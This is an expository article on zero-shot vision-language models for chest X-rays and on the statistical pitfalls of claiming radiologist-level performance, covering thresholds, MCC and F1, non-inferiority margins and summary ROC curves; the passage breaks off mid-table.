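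CLIP compares a photograph with many categories at once, such as "dog", "cat" and "car", and gives them probabilities that add up to 1. On a chest X-ray, a higher probability for one finding would therefore lower the others, although a patient can have both an enlarged heart and an effusion. Tiu and colleagues avoid this by comparing each finding only with its own negation. The negative phrases also seem to improve accuracy. *Xplainer* (2023), which uses phrases for the visible signs of each disease, reports a mean AUC of 0.587 on the CheXpert validation images with positive phrases alone and 0.770 with pairs of positive and negative phrases.

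Suppose the similarities are 0.27 for "atelectasis" and 0.24 for "no atelectasis". Without a scale factor the probability is

exp(0.27) / (exp(0.27) + exp(0.24)) = 0.507

With a scale factor of 100 it is 0.95. This factor is common in code for CLIP models because CLIP learns its scale during training and caps it at 100, according to a reply in the GitHub thread *Why is Cosine Similarity Scaled for Zero-Shot Image Classifcation*. Tiu and colleagues say they apply the softmax to "logits", which in CLIP usually means scaled similarities, but neither their paper nor the instructions for their code gives a factor. *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) describes the same procedure for a different model and uses no scale factor.

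Without scaling, nearly all the probabilities are close to 0.5. An image with similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 gets 0.5025, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag both it and the first image, while a threshold of 0.504 would flag only the first. The right cutoff need not be 0.5, because the two phrases share most of their wording and the image may be slightly closer to one of them for reasons unrelated to the lungs. Finding the cutoff requires trying values on images with known answers.

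The scale factor doesn't change a single model's AUC, because it stretches the probabilities without changing their order. With a scale factor of 100, the threshold of 0.504 becomes 0.83. The scale factor can change the AUC when several models' probabilities are averaged, because scaling gives more weight to the models with the most extreme probabilities.

The reports used to train CheXzero often mention atelectasis, effusions and enlarged hearts, so the model has come across these findings even though it is called "zero-shot" and Tiu and colleagues write of "unseen pathologies". *ELIXR* (2023), which describes a later system with a similar method, notes that the training reports included the findings tested. Tiu and colleagues say that CheXzero cannot be expected to detect a finding that the reports never mention, and that it may fail on "atelectasis" if radiologists described the condition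 in other words.

The advantage of the method is that it can be applied to a new question by writing a new pair of phrases. Tiu and colleagues trained a second model on full reports, with a text encoder that accepts 512 tokens. Given the phrases "the patient's sex is male" and "the patient's sex is female", the model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.936. Its AUC was 0.799 for telling whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front.

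### Where CheXzero still needs human labels

Tiu and colleagues write that their method "requires no labels except for testing". Their limitations paragraph, however, mentions "repeatedly querying performance on a labelled validation set". This is CheXpert's validation set, X-rays from 200 Stanford patients that radiologists labelled by hand. They used it for four purposes:

- to choose the batch size and the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step);
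- to decide which versions of the model to keep, by computing the mean AUC over five findings after every 1,000 batches and saving the model whenever it beat the previous best;
- to pick the ten saved versions, or checkpoints, with the highest AUC, whose probabilities they averaged into the final model;
- to set the threshold for each of the five findings at the value with the best MCC.

The last of these affects only MCC and F1, while the others affect every score. Four passes through the data at 64 pairs a batch take between 14,000 and 24,000 batches, depending on the true number of pairs, so each training run allowed roughly 14 to 23 checks against the labelled images.

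None of this leaks the test answers, because the validation and test patients do not overlap. The number of labels is also small, and Tiu and colleagues point out that 1% of CheXpert is about ten times as many, at 2,243 labelled images. But the validation images come from the same hospital as the test images, so CheXzero's settings were tuned to Stanford before testing. A hospital that wanted to use the model as a yes-or-no detector would have to label some of its own images or trust that Stanford's thresholds also work there.

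Averaging the ten checkpoints raised the mean AUC on the five findings from 0.878 to 0.889, F1 from 0.563 to 0.606 and MCC from 0.473 to 0.523. The gain in MCC matters most for the claim of radiologist-level performance, since the radiologists' average MCC was 0.530.

### Why the loss cannot tell developers when to stop

Labelled images may matter more for this kind of model than the four uses suggest. In *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained models with the standard contrastive loss on 60,000 pairs from MIMIC-CXR. With impressions as the text, the mean zero-shot AUC over 14 findings rose to 0.681 and then fell to 0.611, while the loss kept improving. The AUC did not fall this way for a model with the same image encoder that learned from labels instead.

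The batch of three illustrates their explanation. Images 2 and 3 are both normal, and "Normal chest" and "No acute cardiopulmonary process" are true of both. A model that used only the visible findings could do no better than give each of the two reports a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The losses for these two images in the example are lower, at 0.53 and 0.63, so the model must have picked up something other than the findings, such as a letter marker at the edge of the image or a radiologist's favourite wording. Using these cues lowers the loss, but the phrases in a zero-shot test contain none of them.

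Such collisions are common in radiology. Gao and colleagues sampled batches of 128 and found that the sentence "no lung opacity" was also true of an average of 85 of the other 127 images, all of which training treats as wrong answers. To check that this overlap was the cause, and not something specific to X-rays, they built an artificial dataset of pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders with captions that overlap in the same way. The rise and fall appeared there too. On real X-rays, they looked at where the model found its evidence for an enlarged heart. The most important point lay inside the radiologist's box in 39% of cases at the peak and 21% by the end of training, as the focus drifted to markers and devices.

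Larger batches contain more collisions. CLIP-style training on web images normally benefits from large batches, but the standard method learned almost nothing at 1,024 pairs per batch. This probably helps explain why Tiu and colleagues used a batch size of 64.

Tiu and colleagues give no score for a version of CheXzero chosen without labelled images, so how much its performance would have dropped without them is unknown. Gao and colleagues used a smaller training set, and their test labels for MIMIC-CXR come from software that reads the reports.

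The remedy is to count a text as a correct match for every image of which it is true. Trained on single sentences, the corrected model peaked at 0.816 and ended at 0.814, while the standard method peaked at 0.682. But to find out which sentences were true of which images, the researchers had to run the reports through a labeller, either CheXbert or a language model called MedGemma. The CheXbert version did best on MIMIC-CXR, where the test labels follow the same scheme. On images from elsewhere, the gains were smaller and the MedGemma version did better. Its AUC was 0.866 on CheXpert, against 0.821 for the standard method, and 0.873 against 0.831 on the Vietnamese dataset VinDr-CXR.

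### Comparison with models trained on labels

Tiu and colleagues used the mean AUC over five findings on the 500-image CheXpert test set to compare CheXzero with models trained on labelled images.

| Model | Share of CheXpert training labels used | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deep AUC Maximization, the best supervised model | all | 0.931 |
| DenseNet-121 | all | 0.902 |
| CheXzero, ten checkpoints | none | 0.889 |
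| MoCo-CXR | all | 0.884 |
| ConVIRT | all | 0.881 |
| ConVIRT | 10% | 0.881 |
| CheXzero, best single checkpoint | none | 0.878 |
| ConVIRT | 1% | 0.870 |
| MoCo-CXR | 1% | 0.802 |

ConVIRT and MoCo-CXR first train without labels, then use some labels to learn the findings. In the first stage, ConVIRT trains on X-rays with their reports, while MoCo-CXR trains on X-rays alone.

The best model trained on labels still scores 0.042 higher than CheXzero, and DenseNet-121, a standard network of the same type as CheXNet, scores 0.013 higher. The label-trained models had an advantage because they trained on X-rays from Stanford, where the test images also come from, while CheXzero trained on X-rays from Boston.

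The supervised models also learned from radiologists' reports, because their labels came mostly from CheXpert, which used a program to extract them from reports. CheXzero therefore saves the work of building that program, which Tiu and colleagues stress takes a lot of expertise. It still needs the 227,835 reports, although hospitals produce those anyway.

Zero-shot scores also depend on how the test is run, so small differences between papers are hard to interpret. Tiu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.534 on the CheXpert test set for GLoRIA, an earlier report-trained model. Lai, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *CARZero*, tested GLoRIA's published version on the same five findings and got 0.750.

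### Learning from the images alone

Radiology reports leave out much of what is in an image, and normal X-rays often get the same stock phrase even when the patients' anatomy differs. Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* that training on such text teaches an image encoder to discard detail. They trained their model, RAD-DINO, on 838,000 X-rays without any text. It learned to predict the content of hidden patches of an image and to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same image.

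An encoder trained this way is not linked to language, so it cannot respond to a text prompt. To test it, the researchers froze both it and CheXzero's image encoder and trained a simple classifier on each one's output, using labelled images. The scores below therefore compare the two encoders and are not zero-shot results. They are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are higher when more of a model's alerts are correct and, unlike the AUC, depend on how common the finding is.

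| Finding and dataset | CheXzero's encoder | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of seven findings, VinDr-CXR | 0.400 | 0.528 |
| Enlarged heart, VinDr-CXR | 0.744 | 0.699 |
| Pneumothorax, CANDID-PTX | 0.575 | 0.801 |
| Chest tube, CANDID-PTX | 0.429 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia, RSNA | 0.689 | 0.710 |

CheXzero's encoder did better than RAD-DINO on enlarged hearts, which have a clear outline that reports describe well. RAD-DINO is furthest ahead on thin or faint findings, such as a chest tube or the edge of a collapsed lung. Some of RAD-DINO's lead comes from using larger images, although on CANDID-PTX a version restricted to 224 pixels still beat the encoders trained by matching images with reports. Some also comes from more training data. When Pérez-García and colleagues trained RAD-DINO on about as many images as MRM, a model that learned from reports and from filling in hidden patches, the two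 performed about equally.

Image-only training still needs some labeled images at the end (1,500 for VinDr-CXR), while training on reports needs almost none. More recent models combine the two methods by starting with an image encoder pretrained on X-rays, like RAD-DINO, instead of CLIP's, which was pretrained on photographs, and then training on reports.

### Report-trained models since 2024

Most of the newer models change what text the image has to match, usually with the help of a large language model.

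CARZero (2024) uses a language model to add sentences of the form "There is [disease]" to the training reports, so that the prompts at test time look like text from training. It also replaces the single cosine similarity with cross-attention, a network component that weighs each region of the image according to the text. Lai and colleagues tested each change on ChestX-ray14:

- Simple matching with cosine similarity had an AUC of 0.764 with the prompt "There is [disease]" and 0.796 with "A disease of [disease]", a wording they had found by trial.
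- Adding the template sentences to the training text brought the first prompt up to 0.795.
- Adding cross-attention as well brought it to 0.810.

Rewording the prompt gained 0.032, about twice what cross-attention added on top of the template sentences. Cross-attention lowered the MCC from 0.288 to 0.257, so whether it helps depends on the metric. Finding the best wording by trial requires images with known answers, so this step also uses labels.

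*RadZero* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) splits each report into short sentences with one finding each, 6.45 per study on average, and matches the image with all of them at once. CARZero used one random sentence at a time. RadZero's image encoder was trained only on images and stays frozen, with two new layers on top.

*SentZero* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from RAD-DINO and uses a language model to add a more general version of each detailed sentence in a report. For example, "There is mild opacity in the bilateral lung base" also yields "There is opacity". Training matches the image to both sentences. If the same sentence occurs in another patient's report, an extra term in the loss pulls the most relevant patches of the image towards that sentence.

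This last step addresses the same problem as the correction by Gao and colleagues, but the two groups disagree about the solution. When Yoon and colleagues counted the shared sentences as correct matches, which is close to what Gao and colleagues recommend, the AUC on the Spanish dataset PadChest fell from 0.863 to 0.790. Gao and colleagues saw large gains, but their models learned from fewer pairs and started from a much lower score, and their method spread the credit over all matching texts differently. Either result could therefore be specific to its set-up.

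The table gives zero-shot AUCs on five test sets. CheXzero's come from Lai and colleagues and the others from Yoon and colleagues.

| Model | Open-I | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest | ChestXDet10 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXzero (2022) | 0.726 | 0.712 | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.889 |
| CARZero (2024) | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.796 | 0.923 |
| RadZero (2025) | 0.847 | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.787 | 0.900 |
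| SentZero (2026) | 0.889 | 0.839 | 0.861 | 0.843 | 0.904 |

On CheXpert the four models are within 0.034 of one another. On the other four datasets the newer models beat CheXzero by 0.09 or more, so a comparison on CheXpert alone would not show most of the progress since 2022. CheXpert's five findings are common and appear often in reports, while PadChest has 192 categories, many of them rare.

According to the supplement to *CARZero* (2024), CheXzero's AUC on ChestX-ray14 was slightly lower than CARZero's for enlarged heart (0.837 against 0.852) and effusion (0.850 against 0.873). It was much lower for masses (0.706 against 0.854) and thickening of the lung's lining (0.555 against 0.770). For emphysema it was 0.430, worse than guessing, against 0.808 for CARZero.

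CARZero has the highest score on CheXpert, but Yoon and colleagues warn against making much of this because the test set has only 500 cases. They have a reason to play the dataset down, since their own model scores lower on it, but the warning is fair. The 95% confidence interval for CheXzero's AUC on consolidation runs from 0.823 to 0.947, and the newer models differ by much less than the width of that interval. The same caution applies to SentZero's top score on ChestXDet10, which has 542 test images.

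The larger test sets have many wrong labels. Lai and colleagues describe ChestX-ray14's 22,433 test images as annotated by radiologists, but the official labels come from the NIH program that extracts them from radiology reports. A ranking that holds on both a large set and a small, carefully labeled one is stronger evidence than a ranking on either alone.

Of these methods, *RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) organizes the report text the most. Two radiologists listed 19 concepts, such as pneumothorax, fracture and pacemaker. The reports came from 203,602 examinations at a university hospital in Munich, and a language model on the hospital's own computers extracted the passage about each concept. RadPRISM produces a separate image embedding for each concept, which has to match only the passages about that concept.

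RadPRISM's mean AUC was 0.868 on held-out patients from Munich. A model with the same encoders and reports, but one embedding for the whole report, reached 0.717. This comparison is cleaner than most because only the organization of the text changed. The test labels appear to come from the same language model that prepared the training text, which favours RadPRISM. Three radiology residents checked the language model's output on 200 reports, and its median F1 against their corrections was 0.89. On images from Stanford, RadPRISM reached 0.861 across ten findings that both vocabularies cover, on average 0.025 behind CARZero.

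A language model that turns a report into "There is opacity", or into a list of 19 concepts with labels, does the same job as the labelling programs of 2017 and 2019, so this training is no longer label-free in the sense that CheXzero's was. The developer has less work to do, writing a prompt instead of a set of rules, and the model keeps details such as "mild" and "bilateral" that the old programs discarded. It can also misread a report, and its errors then enter the training data as the old programs' errors did.

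### Whether the model looks in the right place

Several newer models can produce a map showing which part of the image best fits a phrase. Researchers score these maps with the pointing game, which counts a hit if the map's highest-scoring point lies inside the region a radiologist drew. The maps also provide a partial check on whether a correct answer is based on the finding itself.

Models trained on reports often locate large structures well. On the Stanford images, RadPRISM hit the enlarged heart in 98% of cases, about the same as radiologists (97%). For pneumothorax, its AUC was 0.973, but it hit the right region in only 10% of cases (probably one of ten, judging by the width of the confidence interval). CARZero hit the right region in 18%.

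*XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of seven models by a group that did not build CARZero, found CARZero the strongest overall. Yet CARZero correctly located the pneumothorax in under 6% of cases on SIIM, a large public set of pneumothorax images, where Park and colleagues measured its AUC for detecting pneumothorax at 0.924. The model may be detecting the chest drain instead, as in the older datasets that Oakden-Rayner examined, or its map may be too coarse to locate a thin rim of air. CARZero did better on ChestXDet10, at 46%, so the result also depends on the choice of images.

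## How the model's score is compared with the radiologists' scores

Radiologists' yes-or-no answers don't give an AUC, so the two best-known claims that a model matches radiologists are based on other scores. The claim for CheXNet in 2017 is based on F1, and the claim for CheXzero in 2022 is based on both MCC and F1. Each comparison included at most four radiologists.

### CheXNet and four radiologists

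Rajpurkar and colleagues changed their scoring method between the November 2017 version of the CheXNet paper and the final one in December. In the November version, they scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and CheXNet against the majority vote of each of the four possible groups of three radiologists. CheXNet's AUC was 0.828, and the points for all four radiologists and for their average lay below its ROC curve.

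The final version of the CheXNet paper replaces the vote with the mean of each reader's four F1 scores against the other readers. CheXNet was compared with each of the four radiologists, and each radiologist was compared with the other three and CheXNet. The project page of the Stanford ML Group, which developed CheXNet, describes both procedures, but the F1 scores it gives are those of the final version.

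CheXNet's F1 was 0.435 and the radiologists' average was 0.387. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported a difference of 0.051, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.084. One radiologist scored 0.442, slightly above CheXNet, so the other three averaged about 0.37.

Scoring radiologists partly against the model under test looks like a way of favouring the model, but here it narrowed the model's lead. F1 is the same whichever of two readers counts as the truth, because swapping them only turns false positives into false negatives. The score for CheXNet against a given radiologist therefore enters both of their averages. If b is the average F1 between two radiologists, then

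0.387 = (0.435 + 3b) / 4

which gives b = 0.371. Without CheXNet's answers in the reference, the radiologists would have averaged 0.371 and trailed by 0.064.

These two numbers mean that CheXNet agreed with a radiologist more often than two radiologists agreed with each other. A reader can have the highest average agreement without seeing anything the others miss. Suppose three readers rank the images in the same order of suspicion and differ only in how suspicious an image must be before they flag it. One flags 30 images, one flags 60 and one flags 90. The F1 score is 0.50 between the strictest and the most lenient reader, 0.67 between the strictest and the middle one, and 0.80 between the middle and the most lenient. The middle reader averages 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the strictest and 0.65 for the most lenient. A developer can put a model in that middle position by choosing its threshold,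 and Rajpurkar and colleagues do not state how they chose CheXNet's.

The interval of 0.005 to 0.084 also covers only part of the uncertainty, because the bootstrap drew new samples of images but kept the same four radiologists. One of them scored higher than CheXNet and the other three scored well below it, so a different group of four could have changed the result.

### CheXzero and three radiologists

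Tiu and colleagues used a better reference standard, the majority vote of five radiologists on the 500 CheXpert test images. They compared CheXzero with three other radiologists. The table gives their results, with one correction.

| Finding | Radiologists' MCC | CheXzero's MCC | Difference in MCC (95% interval) | Difference in F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five | 0.530 | 0.523 | −0.005 (−0.043 to 0.034) | −0.009 (−0.038 to 0.018) |
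| Atelectasis | 0.548 | 0.468 | −0.078 (−0.154 to 0.000) | −0.045 (−0.090 to −0.001) |
| Enlarged heart | 0.566 | 0.625 | 0.058 (−0.016 to 0.133) | 0.065 (0.013 to 0.115) |
| Consolidation | 0.359 | 0.374 | 0.018 (−0.090 to 0.123) | −0.050 (−0.146 to 0.036) |
| Edema | 0.507 | 0.520 | 0.015 (−0.070 to 0.099) | 0.018 (−0.053 to 0.086) |
| Pleural effusion | 0.671 (printed as 0.548) | 0.628 | −0.040 (−0.096 to 0.013) | −0.034 (−0.078 to 0.008) |

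The published table misprints the radiologists' MCC for pleural effusion as 0.548, repeating the value and interval for atelectasis. That score would put CheXzero 0.080 ahead on effusion, but the table lists CheXzero as 0.040 behind, which implies a radiologist score of about 0.668. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), which tested eight other models on the same images, reports 0.671 for the radiologists on effusion and the same radiologist scores as the CheXzero table for the other four findings. The five scores average 0.530, as Tiu and colleagues report, only if the effusion score is 0.671, so the misprint does not affect their conclusion.

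A second slip is in a figure caption, which gives pleural effusion as the finding on which CheXzero's F1 was significantly higher than the radiologists'. The text and the table both give enlarged heart, and the numbers support this.

The average difference of −0.005 combines differences in opposite directions. CheXzero scored 0.078 below the radiologists on atelectasis and 0.058 above them on enlarged hearts. Both differences were statistically significant on F1 but not on MCC, though the MCC interval for atelectasis ends exactly at zero.

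For consolidation, CheXzero scored higher than the radiologists on MCC but lower on F1. This can happen when a model detects most cases but also raises many false alarms. For a rare finding, MCC is close to the geometric mean of precision and sensitivity, which falls less than F1 does when the two are far apart. A reader with a precision and a sensitivity of 0.38 gets about 0.38 on both measures. A model with a precision of 0.20 and a sensitivity of 0.90 gets an F1 of 0.33 and a geometric mean of 0.42. CheXzero probably flagged consolidation much more often than the radiologists did, and whether that is better or worse depends on how harmful a false alarm is.

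### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

Tiu and colleagues call CheXzero comparable to radiologists because the difference between the averages was not statistically significant. A significance test assumes that the two are equal, and a small test set may not provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. With 20 test images, almost any model would be "not significantly different" from a radiologist.

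The confidence interval is more useful than the significance test. For the average MCC, the data are compatible with CheXzero scoring anywhere from 0.043 below the three radiologists to 0.034 above them. Whether that is close enough depends on how large a deficit matters.

- If a deficit of up to 0.05 is acceptable, the interval supports the claim, because its lower end is −0.043.
- If the limit is 0.03, it does not. CheXzero may be worse by more than that.

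The F1 interval, whose lower end is −0.038, leads to the same two conclusions. For scale, the example model that caught 40 of 50 positive images had an MCC of 0.56. Its MCC would fall by 0.05 if it caught only 36 or 37 of them with the same number of false alarms.

If CheXzero's measured deficit had stayed at 0.005, Tiu and colleagues would have needed about 1,200 images to meet a limit of 0.03, because the width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. They would also have had to set the limit before seeing the result, because someone who already knows that the interval ends at −0.043 could justify a limit of 0.05 to fit it.

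The intervals for single findings are much wider. On MCC, CheXzero could be up to 0.154 worse than the radiologists on atelectasis, 0.096 worse on effusion, 0.090 worse on consolidation and 0.070 worse on edema. Only for enlarged heart, at 0.016, is the possible shortfall within a limit of 0.05. The evidence therefore supports rough parity on the average of the five findings, which is of little use to a doctor checking an X-ray for fluid around the lung. For four of the five findings, the evidence is too weak to support parity.

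Averages can also depend on how researchers calculate them. In *CheXternal*, the eight models had an average MCC of 0.570 on the CheXpert test images and the radiologists 0.568, a difference of 0.002. The simple means of the five findings in the same table are 0.547 and 0.530, a difference of 0.017. The published averages probably pool the answers for all findings before computing a single MCC, which gives common findings more weight. Although the averages are close either way, the models did significantly worse than the radiologists on effusion (−0.050) and significantly better on enlarged hearts (0.077), the same pattern as for CheXzero.

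The radiologists' scores in the two papers match, so both papers appear to use one set of readings of the same images by the same three radiologists. A second paper that finds that a model matches these radiologists adds evidence about models but not about radiologists.

### A non-inferiority test in Japanese lung screening

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new method is worse, and rejects it only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above a margin the researchers set in advance. Small studies tend to fail this test because their intervals are wide.

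Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, applied such a test to lung cancer screening in Ishikawa, Japan, where two physicians read each X-ray. For about 70% of examinations, one of 13 screening physicians reads first, and a board-certified radiologist or lung specialist reads second. The researchers wanted to know whether software could take over the first reading.

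The researchers started with 320,329 examinations from January 2018 to September 2020, of which the two-physician system had flagged 2,882 as suspected lung cancer. From these, they excluded examinations that two experts had read, those with findings outside the lung, and those where they could not mark the lesion afterwards, leaving 1,847. A radiologist who had not seen the software's output drew a box around each lesion. The software was counted as having found the lesion if the centre of the radiologist's box fell inside one of the software's boxes.

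The margin was 5 percentage points, so software could pass only if the data ruled out that it missed at least 92 more lesions than the first readers did.

| Reader | Lesions detected | False positives per normal examination |
|---|---|---|
| First readers | 59.3% | 0.002 |
| Software A | 65.8% | 0.081 |
| Software B | 62.5% | 0.065 |
| Software C | 77.3% | 0.147 |

All three programs passed by a clear margin, even Software B, which had the smallest lead. With 1,847 examinations, the lower end of its interval could not have been below about −1 point, however much the software and the first readers disagreed on individual cases.

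The test covers only detection, and any program can detect more by flagging more. A program that drew boxes over the whole of every lung would also be non-inferior. To support replacing a reader, a study would also need a margin for false alarms. At the rates in the table, Software B would produce about 21,000 false marks over the 320,329 examinations and Software C about 47,000, while the two physicians together flagged 2,882 examinations. The second reader would have to dismiss nearly all of those marks, and Yoshida and colleagues did not measure how long that would take or whether the marks would lead to more referrals.

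The first readers' false-positive figure of 0.002 is too low, though, because it was measured on 5,784 examinations that the physicians had already judged normal. That selection excludes most human false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that human false positives are not properly defined in this group.

The choice of cases also affects the detection rates. The 1,847 lesions are those that the double reading caught, with the expert second reader as the reference standard, so the software got no credit for finding a lesion that both physicians missed. The researchers did not systematically check which lesions turned out to be cancer, so the 59.3% and 77.3% are shares of suspicious shadows, not cancers.

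All three programs came from LPIXEL, a Tokyo company that is also listed among the authors' affiliations. They were research versions that differ from the products it sells. The company had an interest in the result, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong. The study doesn't show how well other vendors' software performs.

### How disagreement in the reference standard hides a gap

Noise makes the hoped-for result harder to show in most experiments, but it makes it easier to claim that a model matches radiologists, because noise in the reference standard pushes good and bad readers towards the same score. If five radiologists split three to two on an image, the majority answer is close to random, and skill hardly helps a reader match it.

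Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, put this into a formula. Let p be the share of the panel that gives the majority answer, and assume that another expert matches the majority with the same probability. The expert's expected accuracy is then p. If a share m of the images is positive, the expected F1 is

F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

For a finding present on 10% of images, an expert who matches the panel 90% of the time has an expected F1 of only 0.64. An expert who matches it 60% of the time has an expected F1 of 0.23, and a coin toss has 0.17.

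They tested this by grouping the CheXpert images by how many of the five panel radiologists agreed, then scoring the three other radiologists and four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, on each group. The radiologists' accuracy was 0.95 when the panel was unanimous and 0.63 when it split three to two, close to the 0.60 that the formula gives for that split.

The models trailed the radiologists mainly on the unanimous images. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the radiologists' F1 on these images was 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were more than 0.22 lower. On the split images, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. A single score over all the images therefore makes the models look closer to radiologists than they are on clear cases.

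Elangovan and colleagues apply the argument to the claim of expert-level performance on this test set, citing F1 scores of 0.60 for the model and 0.62 for the radiologists, which match CheXzero's results. Their warning is reasonable, but the models they re-scored were not trained specifically on chest X-rays, and CheXzero might do better on the unanimous images. Some of their groups also have only 12 images or fewer. They propose reporting scores separately by level of agreement, which requires no extra labelling when several radiologists have already labelled each image.

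The same problem weakens a non-inferiority test, because a poor reference standard shrinks the measured gap between the model and the radiologists and makes the test easier to pass. Studies that aim to show parity therefore have reason to use a stricter reference standard than studies that aim to show superiority.

### Who chooses the threshold

F1 and MCC depend on the threshold a reader uses to call a finding present. If the example model's threshold is lowered so that it catches 45 findings instead of 40, its false alarms triple and its MCC falls from 0.56 to 0.375, even though the model and the images are the same.

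How readily a radiologist reports a finding depends on training and the consequences of mistakes. A radiologist who thinks a missed pneumothorax is far worse than an unnecessary second look will report pneumothorax more often, and will get a lower MCC than an equally skilled colleague who reports it less often. Tiu and colleagues tuned CheXzero's thresholds for MCC, then compared its MCC with that of radiologists who had not adjusted their reading to any score. They kept the same thresholds for the F1 comparison, so CheXzero's advantage from tuning is smaller there.

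The validation images probably also helped CheXzero. According to Jain and colleagues, their labels are the majority vote of three radiologists. Irvin and colleagues, who built the dataset, report that the same three also sat on the panel of five that labelled the test set. CheXzero's thresholds were thus adjusted to the habits of a majority of the test panel. If those three tend to call a borderline heart enlarged, the thresholds will reflect that. The three radiologists compared with CheXzero had no such chance to adapt.

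It is hard to tell how much this helped the model. The validation set has only 200 studies, so the best threshold for a rare finding may depend on a few positive images and work poorly on the test set. A fairer design would set the model's threshold to match the radiologists' average specificity, or show the radiologists examples of the panel's labels before they start.

### A curve against single points

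Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by plotting each radiologist as a point on the same graph as the model's ROC curve. By this comparison, Irvin and colleagues' model beat two of the three radiologists on consolidation and lost to all three on atelectasis. But a point below the curve means only that the model would beat that radiologist at some threshold. The model may do worse than another radiologist at that same threshold, and a hospital has to choose one before it knows the correct diagnoses.

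Replacing the dots with their average causes a more serious problem. Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, so they lie on the same ROC curve, but one is more cautious about calling a finding.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious radiologist | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Less cautious radiologist | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Average of the two | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Point on their shared curve at the same specificity | 0.86 | 0.80 |

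An ROC curve bulges towards the top left, so the midpoint between two points on it lies below the curve. A model with the same curve as these two radiologists would therefore appear to beat "the average radiologist" by 0.09 in sensitivity. This false lead grows as the radiologists differ more in caution.

In *Docs are ROCs* (2020), Oakden-Rayner notes that over 70% of the studies in one review of comparisons between doctors and medical AI reported such averages. His solution came from Lyle Palmer, his professor of statistics and epidemiology, who remarked that this was a meta-analysis problem. Medical statisticians often combine studies of the same diagnostic test from different hospitals, each with its own sensitivity and specificity, by fitting a summary ROC curve through the studies' points. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer propose treating each radiologist like one of those studies.

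The fitting uses the logit scale, where a proportion p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches out values near 0 and 1, so averaging distorts the result less. Averaging the two radiologists' figures on that scale and converting back gives a sensitivity of about 0.83 and a specificity of 0.86, which is slightly above their shared curve instead of far below it. The full statistical model also estimates how much readers vary and how their sensitivity and specificity are correlated, and it gives more weight to those who read more images.

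The method also accounts for uncertainty from the readers. When Oakden-Rayner applied it to the four radiologists in the CheXNet study, the confidence region around their summary curve was so wide that, at their average specificity, sensitivity could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The published interval for their average F1 was 0.330 to 0.442. F1 and sensitivity are different measures, but he considers the published interval far too narrow. By his analysis, four radiologists are too few to establish how well an average radiologist detects pneumonia, which weakens the claim that CheXNet exceeds that average.

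He lists two limits of his method. Some simulation studies have found that summary curves still underestimate performance, and all the readers see the same set of images, so the method understates the variation between cases. He rejects the older method, in which each radiologist rates their confidence on a scale, although it gives every reader a curve. Radiologists outside breast screening rarely score their confidence in daily work, and when an experiment requires it, their ratings cluster at the two ends of the scale.

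Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *Human Versus Machine*, agree that averages put human readers at a disadvantage, but object to drawing any curve for humans. They criticize a curve that joins the best readers' points with straight lines to the corners of the plot. Readers' points cluster where their work requires them to operate, so this curve has almost no data at the extremes and is too low there. Oakden-Rayner's summary curve is built differently, so this objection does not apply to it directly, but any curve fitted to a tight cluster of radiologists is guesswork away from that cluster.

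Of the usual methods, Merry and colleagues prefer matching, in which researchers set the model to the readers' specificity and compare sensitivities. *CheXpedition* (2020) does this for chest X-rays, but it uses the radiologists' mean specificity, so averaging still lowers the radiologists' scores. At that specificity, the models' mean sensitivity for enlarged hearts was 0.617 and the radiologists' was 0.485. For edema, the figures were 0.712 and 0.710. The radiologists were therefore probably slightly better on edema, but the gap on enlarged hearts seems too large to come from averaging alone.

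Merry and colleagues instead recommend a table that lists the best reader or model for each combination of disease frequency and seriousness of errors. Their worked example, on photographs of the retina, appears to apply the disease frequency the wrong way round. With 17.7% of people ill, and false positives and false negatives equally serious, they choose a model with a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.60. It would misclassify about 34% of people, while another operating point in the same table, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.92, would misclassify about 11%.

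The idea is sound, and the two thresholds from the earlier example show how to apply it. On 500 images with 50 positives, the higher threshold gives 10 missed findings and 45 false alarms, and the lower one gives 5 missed findings and 135 false alarms. Moving to the lower threshold catches 5 more findings but adds 90 false alarms, or 18 for each extra finding. A hospital that considers a missed finding more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the lower threshold, even though its MCC is much worse. That may well be the right choice for a collapsed lung in a patient on a ventilator, but it almost certainly isn't for a slightly enlarged heart.

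## What the radiologists in the comparison could see, and who they were

At work, a radiologist gets a chest X-ray with a clinical question, such as whether a patient with a fever and a cough has pneumonia. The radiologist may also have a side view and earlier X-rays to compare, and answers in free text. In a typical reader study, the same radiologist gets one frontal image and a form with boxes to tick. The score measures how well people read under those conditions, which rarely lower the radiologists' performance and the model's by the same amount.

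### One frontal image and a form

The four CheXNet radiologists entered their answers for 14 findings in a standardized data-entry program, without knowing how common each finding was in the test set.

| Ordinary work | CheXNet study | Who probably gains |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical question and history | None | Model |
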